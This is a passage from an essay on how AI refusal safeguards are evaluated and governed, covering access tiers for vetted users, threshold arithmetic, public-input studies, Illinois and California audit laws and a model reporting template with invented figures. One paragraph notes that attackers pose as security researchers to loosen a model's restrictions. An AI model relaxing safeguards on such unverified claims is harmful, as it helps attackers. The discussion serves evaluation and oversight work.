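Comparing only large groups can miss gaps that affect smaller groups within them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found the largest drops in accuracy for users who had both little education and poor English, and an average over all less educated users would partly hide those drops. Sending the same requests for every combination of traits keeps differences in difficulty from distorting the comparison. It also makes sense to decide before testing which combinations matter, and to repeat the test with new requests before concluding that a surprising gap is real.

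### Looser safeguards for verified users

Some groups of users need information that others could use to cause harm. A security team has to know how an attack works, and a biologist may have to work with a toxin. AI companies have begun to loosen their safeguards for such users, as with Anthropic's Mythos and the cybersecurity functions that OpenAI reserved for selected testers of GPT-6 Astra.

Weidener and colleagues attribute the refusals they measured more to how a company provides a model than to the model itself, so a biologist with a different kind of access might be refused far less often.

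A company can justify an access tier without changing its threshold, even though the tier resembles a separate threshold for one group, which many people reject when the group is defined by race. Suppose the company considers a harmful answer 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, so it refuses requests with more than a 1 percent chance of harm. If 1 percent of security requests from the public are harmful, a request whose wording is ten times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones has a 9 percent chance of being harmful, and the company refuses it. If only 1 in 10,000 requests from vetted users is harmful, a request with the same wording has a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful, and the company answers it.

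This is the same arithmetic that led the filter to treat two ethnic groups differently, so correct probabilities can't be what makes the tier acceptable. The tier differs because vetting is based on each person's own job and conduct, and because people can apply for it. People can't apply to join another ethnic group, and an innocent member of one has done nothing to raise its harmful share.

The harm from a wrong decision may also differ between users, which is Long's condition for accepting different cutoffs. A wrong refusal can do more harm to a hospital under attack than to someone who is just curious. That would justify a higher threshold for the hospital even if vetting didn't help the company estimate the chance of misuse. But a stolen or dishonest account in the looser tier gives an attacker more help than one in the public tier.

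Users' stated roles have to be verified outside the conversation. If a model loosened its restrictions for anyone who claimed to be a security researcher, attackers would make the same claim, and AILuminate already includes prompts containing such claims.

People who cannot get vetted are not necessarily more dangerous. Students, independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software may have no employer to vouch for them, and a company may be unable to check documents from some countries. Suppose the public tier refuses 30 percent of legitimate security requests and the vetted tier refuses 3 percent. If 80 percent of legitimate security workers in one country can get vetted, but only 20 percent in another, the average refusal rates are 8.4 and 24.6 percent. The company has set no threshold by nationality, yet legitimate workers in the second country get almost three times as many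 refusals. An evaluator would have to compare the countries across both tiers to find this gap, because checking that thresholds are equal within each tier would not reveal it.

Vetting can also lead to more refusals for users who stay in the public tier. Suppose the public sends 10,000 security requests, of which 100 are harmful, and users who send 6,000 of the harmless ones move to the vetted tier. The remaining 4,000 requests include the same 100 harmful ones, so the harmful share rises from 1 to 2.5 percent. A filter adjusted for this higher share will refuse more of the students' questions, although the students are asking the same things. The company could keep the old filter for the public tier, but it would accept a higher chance of harm for each request it answers near the threshold.

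## Deciding who sets the criteria and what to publish

The company with two access tiers decided by itself how many of the students' questions to refuse. It could instead have consulted the students, followed a published standard or left the decision to a regulator.

| Who could choose | Case for | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model, its users and its safeguards best, and can act quickly | Earns more if the criteria are lenient |
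| A standards body | Gives all developers the same mark | May depend on the companies it tests |
| A regulator | Answers to elected politicians and can enforce a limit | Often lacks specialists and takes years |
| An independent auditor | Has no product to sell and can compare companies | Lives on fees from those companies, and nobody elected it |
| Affected users | Know what a wrong refusal costs them | Do not speak for the victims of harmful answers, who may never use the product |
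| The public | Includes those victims | Has little time to learn the details |

The same people don't have to make every choice. A virologist can judge better than most people whether an answer about a protein would help someone make a weapon. But she has no special knowledge of how many students it is worth refusing to prevent one attack, and the people who would suffer from the refusals or the attack have at least as good a claim to decide that.

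When different parties make these choices, one party's choice can undo another's. Suppose a regulator allows harmful answers to at most 1 percent of the requests a model should refuse, but lets the developer label which requests those are. The model gives harmful answers to 30 of 2,000 such requests, or 1.5 percent, and fails. Fifteen of those answers were to a group of 200 dual-use requests. If the developer relabels that group as requests the model should answer, 15 harmful answers remain out of 1,800 requests, or 0.8 percent, and the same model passes. A regulator that sets a limit therefore has to check the labels too.

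One argument for letting developers set the criteria is that they can act quickly. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. A legislature could hardly have agreed on a threshold in that time, although it could have set one in advance.

### Whether developers should decide how much risk is acceptable

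Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers should not decide how much risk society bears. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought a technologist's role in a democracy ends with estimating the size of a risk, and that it was a sign of autocracy if technical experts also decided whether to accept it.

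Starr also observed that people don't simply add up harms. Under one set of values he described, one person being disabled for a year is worse than 365 people each being disabled for a day. A single cost ratio cannot reflect this, because 1,000 wrong refusals count the same whether they affect 1,000 users or just one.

According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies and organisations focused on AI safety have taken over setting thresholds because governments have not done so, and have used the idea of an arms race with China to justify weaker ones. Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with military systems and critical infrastructure, where a mistake can kill people who never agreed to the risk. Their argument has less force for everyday refusals, because few people would want a legislature to decide whether a chatbot may discuss cleaning products.

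Developers can reply that only they have the necessary information. They see how people use a model, so they can best estimate the share of requests that are harmful, and that share strongly affects the break-even cost ratio between two models.

The reply is a good reason to make developers disclose what they know, but not to let them decide. As in Jeffrey's answer to Rudner, one party can estimate a risk and another can apply its own limit. Technologists can also recommend a limit without imposing it, as Starr did when he proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, based on risks that people accept in everyday life.

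Khlaaf and West's argument is less useful to a company that finishes a model before any public body has set a limit. The company acts on some tolerance for risk whether it releases the model or holds it back. It could at least publish that tolerance and treat it as provisional.

### What people choose when asked

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) had 30 people without AI training assess the fairness of a credit-rating model. The model classified loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, and participants could inspect its predictions for 200 of them. In an individual session of nearly two hours, each participant chose which applicant characteristics mattered for fairness, picked a metric for each one, and set the largest departure from perfect fairness they would tolerate.

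The analysis covers 26 of the participants. On average, they chose six characteristics, including some that discrimination law does not protect, such as whether an applicant had given a telephone number. They paired characteristics with metrics 128 times:

| Metric | What it requires | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing only this characteristic leaves the prediction the same | 31 |
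| Custom metric | Usually a combination of other metrics | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Creditworthy people in each group are equally likely to get a good rating | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Groups get good ratings equally often once relevant factors are the same | 18 |
| Consistency | Similar people get similar predictions | 18 |
| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, plus equal rates of good ratings among people who are not creditworthy | 10 |
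| Demographic parity | Groups get good ratings equally often overall | 0 |

Equal opportunity corresponds to ProPublica's complaint about false positives, since it compares across groups how often the model wrongly turns down people who would repay. The metric closest to Northpointe's criterion tested whether good ratings are equally reliable in each group. Participants chose it at most three times, not counting its use in custom metrics.

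Their role may explain some of this, because Luo and colleagues recruited them as potential borrowers, who, like defendants, are subject to the decision rather than making it. Lenders might have chosen differently. The researchers also excluded four people who thought the model should simply judge each applicant's ability to repay, because this view was about how to build the model, not about its outcomes. It resembles Corbett-Davies and Goel's preference for accurate individual risk estimates, so the exclusion removed one side of a familiar dispute.

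Most of the tolerances were below 6 percent. On average, participants who applied equalised odds to foreign workers allowed 3.2 percent, and those who applied counterfactual fairness to age allowed 6.0 percent. Luo and colleagues contrast this with the 10 or 20 percent that experts commonly allow. The comparison is rough because the 20 percent comes from the four-fifths rule, which compares overall selection rates, and no participant chose that metric. Participants also did not have to give up any accuracy for a stricter limit.

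Such strict limits would be difficult to check. If a model gave good ratings to 80 percent of creditworthy people in both groups, a test of 100 creditworthy people from each group would show a gap of more than 3.2 percentage points between the groups' rates over half the time, by chance alone.

The participants were also mostly young, and all but one had a degree. The study is better evidence that people without AI training can make these choices than it is of what the public would choose. Ten of the 26 participants changed their priorities during the session, so a quick survey might have recorded different answers.

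Luo and colleagues suggest several ways to combine people's choices. Developers could adopt the most popular choices, but these may reflect a majority's prejudices. Participants could negotiate, but they might reach a deadlock. Developers could try to satisfy everyone, but then the participant with the lowest tolerance would in effect set the limit.

In a larger exercise in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for how an AI model should behave and to vote on one another's proposals. The organisers used Polis, an online tool that identifies groups of people who vote alike. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support in all the groups into written principles, and Anthropic trained a model to follow them.

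*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, compared this model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories.

Public input can therefore change how a model behaves, but the exercise is less helpful for setting a pass mark. Participants voted on general principles, not on how many wrong refusals they would accept to prevent one harmful answer. The organisers also left out proposals that divided the groups, such as putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The acceptable number of wrong refusals could easily divide people in the same way.

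### What recent laws leave open

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly independent audits starting in 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) called it the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement, although New York City already required independent audits of automated hiring tools.

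Each developer must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must follow this framework. An auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and so applies thresholds that the developer wrote.

For example, one company might require extra safeguards for any model that completes 10 percent of a set of cyberattacks, while another sets the threshold at 40 percent. If both companies' models complete 20 percent and neither company adds the safeguards, an auditor should report a violation only at the company with the 10 percent threshold. Akerman, another law firm, also reads the law as giving Illinois no power to say which models are good or bad. It compares the law loosely to securities regulation, under which companies disclose information and others judge it.

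The auditor and the developer are not allowed to have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year.

Illinois legislators made some of the value choices themselves. They defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. They excluded risks from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A company therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's model gives it too, although it could under the industry's draft scale for jailbreaks.

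California took a different approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. According to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of "independent verification organizations". These organizations must have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying metrics and methods to assess them. Working groups will gather views on standards. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

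A California State Assembly committee analysed an earlier draft in which a state commission would have written minimum and advanced standards for auditors to apply. Another draft would have given developers an advantage in lawsuits if an approved organisation had certified their model, which would have made the pass mark far more important. The digest of the enacted law contains neither provision and does not specify any result that a system must achieve.

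Under the companion law, only auditors on a state register may sell certain AI audits from 2029, and they must meet standards of independence and integrity (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). At a hearing on an earlier version, the California Chamber of Commerce called a register premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors' work, according to a summary by Citizen Portal.

The Chamber's objection is partly right. A register can show that an auditor is independent, but not whether the limit should be 1 or 5 percent. Waiting for a purely objective limit would not help, because people who agree on all the facts can still prefer different limits. A register at least lets the state remove dishonest auditors.

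More rules may follow the California laws, which a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026) regards as a first step towards audit requirements. DLA Piper reports a draft federal bill under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that requires a study of a similar system.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Auditors may again have to judge each company by its own thresholds unless the companies agree on common ones.

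### A procedure for reporting results

Whoever makes the choices, other people can examine them only if the evaluators publish them. The evaluators should also settle them before they test the model. A reporting procedure could have these steps:

1. Label the requests, put disputed ones in a separate class, and name the people or organisation responsible.
2. Choose the metrics, the judge model and the pass mark. State whether the observed rate has to meet the mark or the upper end of its confidence interval does.
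3. List the rival choices that people seriously defend, and invite critics to add to the list.
4. Give a dated copy of these decisions to someone outside the company.
5. Run the test and publish both error rates, with the counts behind them.
6. Publish the implied cost ratio and the share of harmful requests it assumes.
7. Publish the verdict under each rival choice.

The record below is for a hypothetical chatbot called Model M. All the figures are invented.

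| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requests to answer | 3,000 from ordinary use (2,250 in English and 750 in Spanish) |
| Requests to refuse | 1,800 |
| Disputed requests | 200 about computer security, reported separately |
| Who chose the labels | Six outside specialists, by majority vote |
| Pass mark | At most 5% over-refusal and 2% under-refusal, using observed rates |
| Who chose the pass mark | The developer's safety committee |
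| Over-refusal | 120 of 3,000 (4.0%) |
| Under-refusal | 18 of 1,800 (1.0%) |
| Disputed requests | 190 refused, 10 answered |
| Harmful share of requests in use | Estimated at 1% |
| Implied cost ratio | Between 198 and 594 |
| Verdict | Pass |

The developer's decision to reject two other settings implies limits on how many wrong refusals it considers as bad as one harmful answer. A more permissive setting had over-refusal and under-refusal rates of 2 percent each. By the break-even formula for choosing between two models, rejecting it makes sense only if a harmful answer is worse than 99 × 2/1 = 198 wrong refusals. A more cautious setting had an over-refusal rate of 7 percent and an under-refusal rate of 0.5 percent, and rejecting it makes sense only if a harmful answer is less bad than 99 × 3/0.5 = 594 wrong refusals.

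The permissive setting also met both limits, so the developer could have chosen it and still passed. If only 0.1 percent of requests were harmful, the same decisions would imply a cost ratio between about 2,000 and 6,000, so the record has to include the estimated share of harmful requests.

The developer then reports how the verdict changes under rival choices:

| Choice changed | Over-refusal | Under-refusal | Verdict |
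|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 1.0% | Pass |
| Disputed requests labelled "refuse" | 4.0% | 1.4% | Pass |
| Disputed requests labelled "answer" | 9.7% | 1.0% | Fail |
| Upper end of the 95% interval must meet the mark | 4.8% | 1.6% | Pass |
| Over-refusal limit applies to each language | 3.3% English, 6.0% Spanish | 1.0% | Fail |
| Another judge model | 4.1% | 2.3% | Fail |

The row that labels disputed requests "refuse" assumes that all ten answers were harmful, which gives 28 harmful answers to 2,000 requests.

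The three failures call for different responses. The judge models disagree about whether some answers were harmful, and people can settle much of that disagreement by reading the answers. The Spanish result may be a defect that the developer can fix without making the model less safe. But neither more reading nor more training will settle whether a model should answer the disputed security questions. Security researchers who think it should answer them can see from the record that Model M would be a poor choice for their work, even though it passed.

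### Objections to publishing the choices

Publishing the criteria could help developers game them. A company that knows the limit is 2 percent may stop improving its model at 1.9 percent, and one that knows the test requests can train the model on them. Evaluators can keep the requests secret, as MLCommons does, and publish the labelling rules, the number of requests of each kind and a few samples. An auditor can inspect the rest. Similarly, the Illinois law lets auditors see unredacted documents and requires developers to describe and justify whatever they remove from the published versions.

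Keeping the pass mark secret would allow worse gaming, because a company could change it after a disappointing result without anyone noticing. However, if the law holds companies to the thresholds they publish, as it will in Illinois, their lawyers may advise them to publish vague or lenient ones. A regulator could prevent vague thresholds by requiring numbers, but companies could still choose lenient ones unless the regulator also set its own limit.

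Most of an evaluation's record is fact, even when evaluators admit to making value choices. This answers another objection, that a company that fails could then dismiss the result as a matter of opinion. Model M refused 120 of the 3,000 requests labelled as ones to answer, and anyone who doubts that has to find a mistake in the counting. It is also a fact that the model fails if the disputed requests are ones it should answer, and people can agree on this even if they disagree about how to label those requests.

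Some value choices are also easier to defend than others. Some labels depend on factual mistakes that an expert can correct. Some weights, such as those implicit in Youden's J, have consequences that hardly anyone would accept. Publishing the choices makes it easier to challenge them on these grounds. If Model M's developer wanted to disregard the result for Spanish, it would have to explain publicly why Spanish speakers should face nearly twice the rate of wrong refusals.
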